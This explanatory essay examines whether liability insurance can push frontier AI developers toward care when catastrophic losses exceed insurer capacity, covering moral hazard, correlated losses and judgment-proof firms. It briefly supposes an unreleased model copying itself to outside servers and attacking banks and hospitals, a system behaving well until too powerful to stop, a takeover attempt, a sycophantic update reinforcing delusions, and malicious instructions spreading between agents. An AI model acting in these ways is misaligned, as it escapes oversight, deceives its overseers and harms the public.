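# Can Insurance Discipline Catastrophic AI Risks That Exceed Any Insurer's Capacity?

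## How liability and insurance are meant to make firms careful

Under liability insurance, an insurer pays the damages its client owes to others. Drivers, doctors, factories and oil companies buy it. Because the insurer will have to pay for accidents, it has a reason to set each client's premium according to risk, to inspect, and to turn some applicants away. But the client has less reason to avoid accidents that somebody else will pay for. Legal scholars and economists have long disagreed about which effect is stronger. The disagreement now extends to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because some of the accidents people fear from those models would cost more than any insurer could pay.

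Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model, and the model copies itself to servers outside the company, breaks into systems that banks and hospitals rely on, and does $500 billion of damage before anyone stops it. Nearly all the people harmed have never dealt with the developer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) uses a milder version of this story as an example of a catastrophe that falls on strangers. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which develops standards and risk models for insuring AI, so he has a stake in the answer. If insurers had agreed to pay $900 million of the damage, would that have given them enough reason and enough power to make the developer more careful beforehand?

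### Liability to strangers

Customers who fear a dangerous product can buy from another firm, but strangers it might injure have no business to withdraw. The main thing that makes a firm count strangers' losses is therefore tort law, which lets injured people sue. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives an example in which an accident would cost strangers 100 and has a 15% chance of happening if the firm takes no precautions. Moderate precautions cost 3 and cut the chance to 10%, while high precautions cost 6 and cut it to 8%. The cost of precautions plus the expected loss is 15 with no precautions, 13 with moderate ones and 14 with high ones. Moderate precautions are therefore best for society as a whole, but a firm that doesn't have to compensate strangers will spend nothing on precautions.

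Two liability rules can change that. Under strict liability, the firm pays for any harm it causes, without proof of carelessness. Its own bill then equals the total bill, so it picks moderate care. Under negligence, it pays only if its precautions fell short of a standard set by the court. If that standard is moderate care, the firm can spend 3 and owe nothing, or spend nothing and face an expected bill of 15, so it again picks moderate care.

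Negligence requires courts to know much more, though. A judge has to work out what each precaution would have cost and how much it would have helped, and the standard can't cover anything the court can't observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror. For an AI developer, it might be how hard the staff tried to explain a worrying test result.

The two rules also differ in how much of a risky activity they lead a firm to do. Economists distinguish care, or how cautiously the firm acts, from activity level, or how often it acts. Shavell first worked out the consequences of this distinction in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). If each round of the activity requires care costing x and carries a chance p(x) of an accident causing harm h, society does best when the firm stops once another round is worth less than x + p(x)h. Under negligence a careful firm never pays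 for the harm, so it continues until another round is worth less than x alone. With the numbers above, a training run worth 5 to the developer goes ahead under negligence because it costs the developer 3, although the full cost to everyone is 13. Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that this excess activity matters more when the expected harm remaining after due care is larger.

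Negligence is the ordinary rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for activities like using explosives. They generally require that the activity be highly dangerous even when done with reasonable care, and that it be uncommon. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell 2018) argues that courts should drop the second requirement. Few companies train frontier models, so that requirement looks easy to meet, and the dispute would be over whether training them is highly dangerous even with reasonable care.

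### What an insurer sells

The client pays a premium, and the insurer promises to pay certain losses. The premium has to cover at least the expected payout. For example, a 10% chance of paying $1,000 costs the insurer $100 on average, before expenses and profit. The deductible is the part of each loss that the client pays first. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay under one policy.

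For large risks, several insurers divide the loss into layers, each of which begins at an amount called its attachment point. Suppose our developer bears the first $100 million itself, one insurer pays the next $400 million, and a second insurer takes a $500 million layer that attaches at $500 million. Either insurer may buy reinsurance, which means giving another company part of the premium to take on part of its possible loss. The cover stops at $1 billion, so the other $499 billion of a $500 billion loss falls back on the developer, which may well be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages a court could award.

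A backstop is a government promise to pay some or all of the losses that private insurers do not cover. The government can pay losses above the limits of private coverage, or it can share losses with the insurers.

The insurers in this example stand to lose less than 0.2% of the damage. They have good reason to care whether a billion-dollar accident happens, but they lose the same amount whether the damage comes to $1 billion or $500 billion. A precaution that only limits damage beyond the first billion is therefore worth nothing to them.

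Although that stake is small, the terms of insurance greatly affect how liability works in practice. According to figures Shavell cites, liability insurers paid about $61 billion of the roughly $65 billion that Americans received in tort payments in 1990. Much of the effect that fear of a lawsuit has on an insured firm's behaviour therefore depends on the premium, limit and conditions of its policy.

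### Moral hazard, and what insurers can do about it

Moral hazard means that a party has less reason to take care once someone else bears the loss. Its severity depends on what the insurer can observe.

Shavell imagines a firm with a 5% chance of causing a fire that would cost others $1 million. Fire extinguishers would cut the chance to 1%. An insurer can check for extinguishers, so it can charge a firm that has them $40,000 less. The firm will then install them whenever they cost less than that, so insurance hasn't weakened its incentive to take care. But an inspector can't easily verify a precaution like careful handling of flammable materials. A fully covered firm gains nothing by taking it, so the insurer has to assume the firm won't and charge $50,000. The firm and the insurer may do better with partial cover. If the policy pays only $600,000, the firm has $400,000 of its own at stake,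 and a precaution that cuts the risk to 1% saves it $16,000 in expected losses. It will take the precaution if it costs $10,000, and its premium will fall to $6,000. It won't if the precaution costs $20,000, even though that would prevent $40,000 in expected losses.

Shavell concludes that liability insurance is desirable even here, because the firm prefers having it and victims are fully compensated for any accident. This argument is strong for ordinary risks, but it depends on victims being paid in full, and in the $500 billion case they wouldn't be. Shavell treats firms' inability to pay as a possible reason to regulate insurance.

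The more ambitious claim is that insurers can leave the world safer than it would be without them. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the case in *Outsourcing Regulation* and in a shorter version for the Cato Institute. Once a client has paid its premium, they argue, every covered accident that doesn't happen is money the insurer keeps. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can also charge less and win business from its rivals. The means available to it are these:

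- It can leave some of the loss with the client, through a deductible or a percentage share of each claim.
- It can charge a risk-priced premium, which rises or falls with the danger posed by the particular firm. This works like a tax on danger. The client sees what each precaution would save and buys those that cost less.
- It can inspect. Pollution insurers send engineers to examine the construction of landfills and the disposal of waste, and to advise the operators.
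- It can make cover conditional on particular safety practices, and refuse a claim if the client broke the terms or lied in its application.
- It can refuse to insure. Where a law or a customer requires cover, refusal may stop the activity. Elsewhere the firm can simply carry on uninsured.
- It can pay for safety research, or lobby for stricter rules. American car insurers fund crash tests, and they pressed for compulsory airbags.

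Firms do too little safety research because their competitors can often use the discoveries for free. An insurer that covers most of an industry recovers more of the benefit from research it funds, because claims fall across all its clients.

Some evidence suggests that inspection changes behaviour, at least among drivers. Trout cites work by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman on American motorists who let insurers monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. Those who signed up were already safer drivers, and they became about 30% safer when monitored. It is unclear how far this finding applies to a company with thousands of employees.

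The tools also have a serious weakness, because a liability insurer pays for what its client legally owes, which isn't the same as the harm the client does. A client that destroys records of its negligence reduces what it owes without reducing the harm. Trout regards this as the worst way for the approach to fail, and points to insurers that coached clients in box-checking or helped them hide damaging information. This is a further reason he favours clear and strict liability, since hiding fault saves a firm less money if it owes damages regardless of fault. He had already conceded, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), that insurers' standard tools reduce moral hazard but don't eliminate it. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, who strongly support insurance and all work for or with the same company, say in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that sophisticated risk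 models for frontier AI are still missing. An insurer can't reward a precaution without some idea of how much it reduces risk.

### The net regulatory effect

The dispute is over what Trout calls the net regulatory effect, the reduction in harm that remains when insurers' loss prevention outweighs the moral hazard their cover creates. His model starts with an ideal world in which firms are rational and well informed, markets work, and courts fully enforce liability. Firms in that world already take the right amount of care, so insurers can't improve on it. An insurer can help only if something has distorted the firm's incentives and the insurer's own incentives are better.

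In an example using Shavell's numbers, two firms are strictly liable, but one knows the true odds of an accident and the other believes they are a third as high. The second firm thinks moderate care would save it less than 2, so it won't spend the 3 that such care costs. The table shows the true expected harm to strangers, assuming that an insured firm must hold full cover and that its insurer knows the true odds.

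| Firm's estimate of the odds | No insurance | Insurer can check care | Insurer cannot check care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| One third of the true figure | 15 | 10 | 15 |

Insurance either changes nothing or makes matters worse when the firm is well informed. When the firm is overconfident, an insurer that can check its precautions offers 5 off the premium for care that costs 3. The firm accepts, and expected harm falls by a third. But the firm wouldn't have bought this policy by choice, because it thinks the premium is far too high. This is one reason Trout expects insurance would have to be compulsory to do much good here.

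Overconfidence is one of several distortions that Trout finds among frontier developers. Some may be judgment-proof, and they are racing for market share. They may also have less reason to take care or insure because they expect a government rescue, a problem known as charity hazard. And the company most willing to build the most powerful system first is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. Trout thinks the potential for improvement is greatest for catastrophic accidents that hit strangers, since customers do so little to discipline firms over those. This seems right, but the improvement is only potential. The table is based on the assumption that the insurer knows the odds, and Trout accepts that the shortage of accident data hampers insurers too.

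### Paying, spreading and preventing

People defend liability insurance on three grounds that are easy to confuse. It can compensate victims, spread risk so that no single firm or household bears a ruinous loss, and prevent harm.

An arrangement may do well at one of three goals, compensating victims, spreading losses and preventing accidents, and badly at another. If every developer paid the same flat fee into a fund, the fund might compensate victims and spread the loss widely, but no developer would save money by being careful. A fine paid to the government might prevent accidents but give the victims nothing. Abraham's *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention* describes the tort system as ambivalent about liability insurance, which is welcome partly because an insured defendant is more likely to be able to pay. Most lawyers treat compensation as the main point of accident law. Shavell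 argues instead that liability's contribution today is to give people a reason to avoid causing harm, since victims can get compensation from their own insurance or from the state.

Whether insurance can discipline frontier developers is a question about preventing harm. Societal-scale harm is harm too large for private insurance markets to cover. In the most extreme cases, such as human extinction, prevention is the only aim left because nobody would be alive to collect on a policy.

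Prevention by insurers is also limited mainly to accidents. A firm can't buy cover for harm it does on purpose, and insurers can only partly prevent attacks by outsiders. If terrorists used a model to design a biological weapon, the developer might be liable for weak safeguards, and its insurer could have insisted on better ones. But the insurer has no contract with the terrorists, who may respond to better security at one company by turning to another. Insurance can even attract attackers, as Trout notes of kidnapping and ransomware, because a criminal who knows the victim has cover can expect a larger ransom. An insurer could do more about the escaped model in the $500 billion case, because its developer chose how to test it and what to connect it to.

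## How large an AI loss private insurers can carry

The developer in the $500 billion example had $900 million of insurance. Real developers seem to have much less coverage for AI risks; OpenAI, for example, reportedly has about $300 million.

Insurers may decline to cover a loss because it is too large, too correlated with their other losses, or too poorly understood to price. A $500 billion accident is too large because paying for it would ruin them. A fault in a model that ten thousand businesses use may cost each business only $1 million, but it hits many policyholders at once, so pooling doesn't spread the losses. And an insurer may easily have enough money to cover a mistake by an automated purchasing system, yet have no idea whether to expect one such mistake a year or fifty.

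These problems have different remedies. Insurers can reduce their ignorance with tests, inspections and records of past accidents. They can limit correlation by insuring clients who rely on different models, or by excluding shared failures from coverage. But even complete information wouldn't give them the money to pay for a $500 billion loss. The problems of size and ignorance often come up together. According to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026), insurers doubt they can cover large AI losses because they lack reliable data and fear the costs could be exceedingly high.

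### From $50 million to losses nobody can pay

Capacity is the largest loss that an insurer, or the whole market, is able and willing to cover. Insurers that sell AI-specific policies offer little of it. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times. Specialist AI policies generally stop at $25 million to $50 million per client, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

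CSIS cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, arranged through the broker Aon. The newspaper attributed the figure to people familiar with the policy. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said that insurers did not yet have enough capacity for the companies that provide frontier models.

Established lines of insurance go much higher. A single large company can buy billions of dollars of cover for its property or marine cargo. Trout thinks about $20 billion is the most the private market could provide to any one company. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a single catastrophe with losses in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers without exceeding what they can pay. It considers much larger losses all but uninsurable privately. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting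 Company led the report, with co-authors from insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI. The company sells AI cover and so has reason to be optimistic about what insurers can carry, which makes its view of the larger losses more credible.

Insurers pay far more than $20 billion in an ordinary year. Global insured losses from catastrophes exceeded $100 billion in 2025, a below-average year, according to Insurance Thought Leadership. But those losses came from many separate wildfires, storms and other events, and insurers had collected premiums for them from a vast number of customers, whereas only one customer pays for a developer's policy.

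American property and casualty insurers, which cover things like buildings, cars and legal liability, have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion. Surplus is what insurers have left after setting aside enough to meet their existing obligations. Although this is more than twice the cost of the $500 billion accident, the industry couldn't spend it all on AI losses, because the same money backs every other policy those companies have sold, including those against hurricanes, earthquakes and car crashes. The loss would also fall unevenly, so some insurers would fail long before the surplus ran out. Trout's $20 billion is a little under 2% of the industry's surplus.

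Some losses exceed the whole surplus. Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from Covid-19 at over $10 trillion in the United States alone, and many experts worry that AI could help terrorists start a pandemic.

| Amount | What it represents |
|---|---|
| $50 million | Munich Re's limit for errors by AI models in October 2026, according to the Hindustan Times |
| Up to $300 million | OpenAI's reported cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, cited by CSIS |
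| Billions | Cover that one large company can buy in established lines, according to CSIS |
| About $20 billion | Trout's ceiling for any one company |
| Over $100 billion | Insured catastrophe losses worldwide in 2025, according to Insurance Thought Leadership |
| About $1.1 trillion | Combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers, which backs all their policies |
| Over $10 trillion | Direct health-related losses from Covid-19 in the United States, according to Trout and colleagues |

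These amounts suggest that ignorance and correlation, rather than size, currently limit AI cover and explain the gap between $300 million and $20 billion. Insurers already put billions of dollars behind a single client when they understand the risk, so they have the money to offer OpenAI ten times the cover it reportedly has. Trout and colleagues think that businesses using AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight, could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data, standards and testing. Somewhere above $20 billion, size becomes the limit, and better modelling won't help much.

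Developers' reluctance to buy doesn't seem to explain the gap. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that this much isn't available. He sells AI insurance, though, and the companies' willingness to buy is hard to judge without knowing the price.

Investors outside the insurance industry could somewhat increase the size of the loss that insurers can cover. An insurer can issue a catastrophe bond, whose buyers earn high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Capital markets have far more money than insurers do. But investors must put the full payout in a trust from the start, which makes this protection expensive, and such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Buyers of an AI bond would also know much less about frontier models than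 the companies that built them.

### What makes a risk insurable

Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria of insurability in 1982, and the industry still uses them. Five concern the losses. They should happen at random and often enough for insurers to estimate their frequency, the average loss should be moderate, the largest possible loss should be within the insurer's means, and the client shouldn't know much more about the risk than the insurer does. Two concern the market. Premiums must cover the insurer's costs while remaining affordable, and clients must find the policy limits acceptable. The last two require the cover to be legal and consistent with public policy.

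In *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, written for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied the criteria for insurability to generative AI. They found that the worst problems were the maximum possible loss, the average loss, and the gap in information between client and insurer.

CSIS describes this assessment inconsistently. In its detailed discussion, generative AI fails those same three criteria, has trouble with five and passes one. In its list of key judgments, generative AI fails three and is at risk on the other six, and loss frequency replaces average loss among the failures. The original report supports the detailed discussion, since the Geneva Association (2025) expects AI losses to become frequent enough in the medium term to estimate. It also calls its ratings subjective, so the exact count shouldn't carry much weight.

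But estimating loss frequency is a real problem for catastrophes. The Geneva Association assessed business risks such as false output, copyright claims and deepfake fraud, and left wider societal risks for separate study. Insurers may soon see many cases of false output, but they can't learn the frequency of $500 billion accidents from experience, because that would take more such accidents than the world could withstand.

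Insurers also understand AI risks poorly, which is a separate problem from the size of the maximum loss. In mid-2025, the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market and found that insurers often couldn't tell whether a client used AI at all, and that most answers reflected opinion rather than data.

The average-loss criterion combines two concerns: how large losses are and how poorly they are understood. The Geneva Association worried that AI incidents could be very expensive, while CSIS stresses how widely their cost varies. Air Canada lost C$812 over a refund policy its chatbot invented, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, though comparing the two exaggerates the problem because they were quite different kinds of claim. Losses that vary widely can still be insurable. Fires range from a burnt kitchen to a destroyed refinery, but fire insurers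 can estimate how often each happens from decades of claims.

Insurers usually enter a new field by selling a little cover, collecting claims data and gradually offering more. Trout and colleagues doubt that this will work for AI agents, because the length of the tasks that agents can finish is doubling about every four months, and claims on old systems are a poor guide to new ones. They want insurers to test the current system instead. Tests should help with common errors, but they reveal less about rare disasters, and insurers can't always run them. Anthropic, for example, restricts access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers can't evaluate frontier models because of such restrictions and because benchmarks are now too easy.

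### How one fault becomes thousands of claims

Suppose 10,000 businesses each buy a $1 million policy from one insurer against errors by their AI systems, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim this year. If the errors are independent, the insurer expects 100 claims, or $100 million. It will almost never see more than 130, so it needs about $30 million beyond the expected cost to be fairly safe.

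Now suppose all the businesses use the same model, which has a 1% chance of a fault that hits every one of them. The expected cost is still $100 million, but if the fault occurs, the insurer owes $10 billion, so it must have that much available. If its investors want a 10% annual return on the money they put at risk, the cover costs about $1 billion a year more than the expected claims. A policy with an expected payout of $10,000 would then cost around $110,000, which few businesses would pay. Insuring more businesses doesn't help, because each one adds $1 million to what the insurer would owe.

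The real market is closer to this second case than insurers would like. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Martin Eling, who worked on the Geneva Association's assessment, warned in a 2019 Brookings article that AI losses might spread around the world so fast that insurers couldn't protect themselves by insuring clients in different countries.

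Researchers count five mechanisms by which AI losses could accumulate across different lines of insurance in RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Trout and colleagues, one of whom works at RAND, describe six sources of accumulation:

- A model provider introduces a flaw that reaches every product built on its model. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, and withdrew the update a week later after users found that it could reinforce people's delusions.
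- A software company makes a mistake in a widely used application. One vulnerability, which could have leaked customer data, affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform.
- A cloud provider goes down. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the computing services that agents run on.
- Attackers find a weakness common to many models, such as malicious instructions that spread from one agent to the next. Researchers have demonstrated attacks of this kind, but none has yet caused a major loss.
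- A court or legislature widens liability, which raises the cost of claims against many unconnected clients. Unexpected changes in the law helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.
- Agents from different businesses interact in harmful ways that nobody designed, much as trading algorithms have caused sudden market crashes.

These risks are lower because each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, most application developers keep a backup with another provider, and companies patch flaws quickly. CSIS argues that losses are still more correlated in AI than in cyber insurance, since a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software. But it also cites the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when one faulty update disabled computers at companies around the world, as a precedent for the failure of a shared model,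 so AI and cyber risks probably differ in degree rather than in kind.

Correlation also affects insurers' willingness to cover the developer. If an escaped model damages banks and hospitals, one insurer may owe money under the developer's liability policy, the banks' cyber policies and the hospitals' business-interruption policies. Its investments may lose value at the same time, because much of the American stock market's recent growth has come from AI companies. An insurer might therefore turn down a $500 million policy even if it could easily pay that amount in the absence of other losses.

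Insurers currently control how much they could lose across many policies at once by capping policies at tens of millions of dollars and excluding large failures of the underlying models. But an insurer that excludes those failures has no financial reason to care whether the developer prevents them.

### The market in late 2026

Most of the AI risk that insurers carry is in ordinary cyber, professional and general liability policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. Insurers call this silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout et al.) estimates that it made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. Aon gives a similar figure for AI risks generally in the Hindustan Times article, but three of the paper's co-authors work at Aon, so the two estimates probably aren't independent.

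Insurers might end up paying for more of an AI accident than the limits on AI policies suggest, because other policies may cover it without mentioning AI. Insurers haven't priced this "silent cover" and have asked few questions about the risk, so it gives nobody a reason to be careful. Clients also can't be sure they're covered. Some policies may define a "user" as an employee or contractor, and so might not cover the actions of a rogue AI agent.

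Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to do so. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to a review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Some of the wording is very broad. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a client might lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentions AI.

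Approved exclusions aren't necessarily in use. AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its own, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are also narrowing cover less visibly, through changes to definitions, standard forms and application questions. In October the broker Marsh told leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere. Over 90% of the 600 corporate insurance buyers in the Geneva Association's survey said they needed cover for generative AI. More than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it, though the association advises caution about the answers on price.

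CSIS describes the insurers as regulating by withdrawal. This fairly describes their effect on businesses that use AI, since many can't win contracts or loans without insurance. It fits frontier developers less well, because they are going ahead with little cover and relying on their own assets.

Anthropic acknowledges the shortage in its draft registration statement, the document that an American company files with the securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. The company announced in June 2026 that it had submitted the draft confidentially. In a passage quoted by the National Law Review, Anthropic warns that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It adds that it may be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

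Anthropic's statement is weak evidence of the market's size, since companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. Still, Anthropic would presumably rather tell investors that it is well insured, and its statement agrees with what brokers and insurers have said. The statement mentions a lack of expertise as well as capacity, and money alone wouldn't supply the expertise.

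### Can insurers price a risk they haven't seen?

Trout looks for an answer in the earlier risks of nuclear accidents, terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics. He concludes that insurers price uncertainties well only when they recognise them in advance.

Nuclear power is the best evidence that insurers can price rare disasters. Trout and colleagues hold that insurers were rating nuclear accidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s, despite having very little data. They give much of the credit to on-site inspections and the insurers' own engineers. But serious accidents are so rare that a wrong estimate could go unnoticed for decades. Private insurers also refused to cover commercial nuclear power at any price the utilities could pay until Congress created a federal backstop in 1957. Even now, they carry only about the first $500 million of an accident's losses. They may have priced that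 layer well, but that doesn't show they can price the full losses from a meltdown.

Trout uses terrorism as an example of the opposite. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers covered it in ordinary property policies without pricing it properly. The attacks destroyed property worth about $42 billion in 2026 dollars. Insurers then excluded terrorism so widely that airlines and large construction projects stopped until the government intervened. This supports Trout if the risk was unforeseen, but insurers had some warning. Terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, and reinsurers had abandoned the British terrorism market after IRA bombings in London in 1992 and 1993, yet American insurers kept including terrorism in their policies.

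Pandemics pose another problem for Trout's claim. American insurers did recognise the danger after the SARS outbreak of 2003. They responded in 2006 by introducing a standard exclusion for losses caused by viruses, so they never had to find the right price for covering them. Many owners therefore had no cover when Covid-19 closed their businesses in 2020.

Cyber losses first produced claims under policies written for other risks. Insurers then added exclusions, and a separate cyber insurance market developed over about 20 years. Insurers learned enough to sell billions of dollars of cyber cover a year at premiums they found acceptable, but they did much less to improve security. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose work CSIS discusses, found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover while enforcing their security requirements inconsistently.

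I would expect

 the same split with AI: insurers will learn to price its routine errors and will exclude or tightly cap the disasters. The four histories support only a weaker version of Trout's claim. Insurers do badly when a risk sits unpriced in policies written for something else. Once they take notice, they may price it, as they did with the first layer of nuclear losses, or they may just leave.

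If insurers wait until after a disaster to withdraw, their withdrawal could cause further damage. Trout and colleagues imagine an AI catastrophe that causes about $100 billion of direct damage and wipes out several trillion dollars of American GDP over five years, as insurers withdraw, businesses stop adopting AI and investors sell. The direct damage alone is about five times Trout's ceiling for one company.

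However, the attacks of 2001 don't support so large a multiplier. By the same report's figures, they caused about $56 billion of direct loss of life and property and about $150 billion of losses in total, a ratio of less than 3, while the AI scenario requires 20 or more. Trout and his co-authors cite models of cyber catastrophes and the American economy's current heavy dependence on AI investment. These are reasons to take the scenario seriously, but nobody has yet built the formal models of AI catastrophes that would show how likely it is.

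## Developers that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Private insurers might pay $20 billion of a $500 billion loss. The victims would have to get the other $480 billion from the developer, and a court can't collect more than the company has. A company also has little financial reason to prevent damage it could never pay for.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gave the standard analysis. In one example, an electric utility with $100 million of assets is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could do billions of dollars of damage, but the utility can't lose more than its $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that isn't worth the risk, and then spend too little on safety.

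Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, expresses the argument as a formula. Let A be the firm's assets, H the harm an accident would cause, x the cost of precautions, and p(x) the chance of an accident given those precautions. Society does best if the firm minimises x + p(x)H. A strictly liable firm instead minimises x + p(x) × min(A, H), where min(A, H) is the smaller of the two amounts. The two sums are equal as long as the firm can pay for the harm in full. Once H exceeds A, further increases in H have no effect on how much the firm spends on precautions.

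### A developer with $50 billion

A hypothetical developer with $50 billion of assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. Precautions costing $1 billion a year would cut that chance to 0.5%, preventing $2.5 billion of expected harm a year, so society would benefit from them. But the developer can lose only its $50 billion, so the precautions would reduce its own expected losses by just $0.25 billion a year, and it would not buy them. They would save the developer more than they cost only if it had more than $200 billion to lose.

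The developer also takes on too much risky work. Without precautions, it causes $5 billion of expected harm a year and expects to pay $0.5 billion of that. It will therefore go ahead with work worth $2 billion a year to it, which leaves society $3 billion a year worse off. It also will not pay for anything that only limits the damage. An emergency shutdown system that halved the harm to $250 billion would be worth nothing to it, because it would go bankrupt either way.

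Such a developer has little reason to buy insurance. Full cover would cost at least $5 billion a year, and nine-tenths of the premium would go toward losses that the developer would never have had to pay for. Shavell shows that such a firm won't buy any cover if it cares only about its average profit, and that if it dislikes risk, it will buy cover only when its assets are above some threshold. This is the classic argument for compulsory insurance, and Trout thinks studies of environmental accidents support it.

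But requiring insurance gives the developer little extra financial reason to take precautions if insurers can sell only $20 billion of cover. Suppose the developer has to buy that much, and its insurer can check the precautions. Taking them would cut the premium by $0.1 billion. Together with the $0.25 billion the developer already saves, that makes $0.35 billion, far less than the $1 billion cost. If the insurer can't check, the cover only slightly weakens the developer's incentive to take precautions. The developer loses everything in a disaster with or without cover, and paying the $0.2 billion premium leaves it with slightly less to lose. However, the insurer could still demand the precautions as a condition of cover.

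The developer's incentive to take precautions also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, the precautions halve what it expects to pay in damages, while under negligence they eliminate it if courts treat them as due care. That doubles the savings, so a developer would buy the precautions once it had more than $100 billion to lose, rather than $200 billion. The developer with $50 billion would not buy them under either rule. Shavell finds the judgment-proof problem less severe under negligence for this reason, which counts somewhat against Trout's preference for strict liability. But the finding isn't general, since *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches the opposite result in a model where precautions cost money rather than effort.

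The economist Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that victims of a bankrupt firm can't collect the money it spent on safety. They therefore bear part of the cost of its precautions, and in theory this subsidy might even make a poor firm too careful. Shavell replies that the effect matters less when accidents are unlikely. In the example, the chance of a disaster after the precautions is 0.5%, so victims bear an expected $5 million of the $1 billion cost. If the chance were 40%, they would bear $400 million. The subsidy therefore does little to encourage precautions against rare disasters. As Trout notes, it also applies only to precautions that make an accident less likely, not to those that make it smaller.

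### Bankruptcy, exhausted insurers and extinction

People use "judgment-proof" for situations that need different remedies. In the mildest, the damage would bankrupt the developer, but insurers could pay for it. A start-up with $2 billion, for example, might do $15 billion of damage, which the market has the capacity to insure. If the start-up has to hold $15 billion of cover, its victims get compensation and its premium can reflect nearly all the harm it might do.

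In a larger disaster, the courts would still exist and could take everything the developer had, but the developer and its insurers together couldn't cover the full loss. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that no single AI company could pay for a sufficiently large catastrophe. For comparison, he cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina cost $125 billion and that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. More private insurance can't solve this problem, and the remaining loss falls on the victims unless other developers or taxpayers pay it.

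Extinction is different because nobody would survive to sue or to hear the case. A developer with $100 trillion would pay no damages, just like one with nothing. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate injurers who can't pay from those who are never held liable, two problems that earlier writers had often treated as one. Extinction belongs with the second. If q is the chance that a court holds the developer liable, the developer's expected payment is p × q × min(A, H). More assets or insurance can raise only min(A, H), so they can't increase the expected payment for extinction, where q is zero.

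In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) calls this an "extreme judgment-proof problem" and notes that governments couldn't pay either. He and the legal scholar Gabriel Weil have therefore proposed ways to charge developers before a catastrophe that could leave no one alive to compensate.

Ordinary liability might still reduce the risk of extinction indirectly. Trout expects preventing smaller catastrophes to help prevent extinction too, to the extent that the two risks are correlated. Better containment, for example, could stop both a model that steals from banks and one that tries to take over the world. This is plausible for accidents that vary in size, but the argument is weaker if a dangerous system behaves well until it is too powerful to stop, because there would be no smaller accidents to sue over.

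### Would the wish to survive be enough?

Extinction would kill a developer's managers, employees and shareholders along with everyone else, and no amount of insurance would protect them. If they understood the danger and could control it, their own survival would give them a strong reason to be careful, even without the threat of a lawsuit. Pollution and oil spills are different because a company's owners can live far from the damage.

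Even then, the reason would be too weak. A self-interested founder weighs only his own death, and perhaps the deaths of people he loves, just as a judgment-proof firm weighs only its own assets. Some people accept a 1% chance of dying to climb a mountain. A founder who accepted the same chance for a fortune or a place in history would impose it on about eight billion other people, for an expected 80 million deaths. Most founders presumably care about those people too, which gives them a further reason for caution, but the law can't assume that every founder cares enough.

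Overconfidence weakens the motive further. Trout cites research showing that people often treat very small probabilities as zero, and that they may estimate an average risk correctly but believe their own risk is lower. Awareness of the danger may therefore not be enough to deter a developer who believes his own company will be more careful than the rest. Friedman reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at between 10% and 25%, yet Anthropic builds frontier models.

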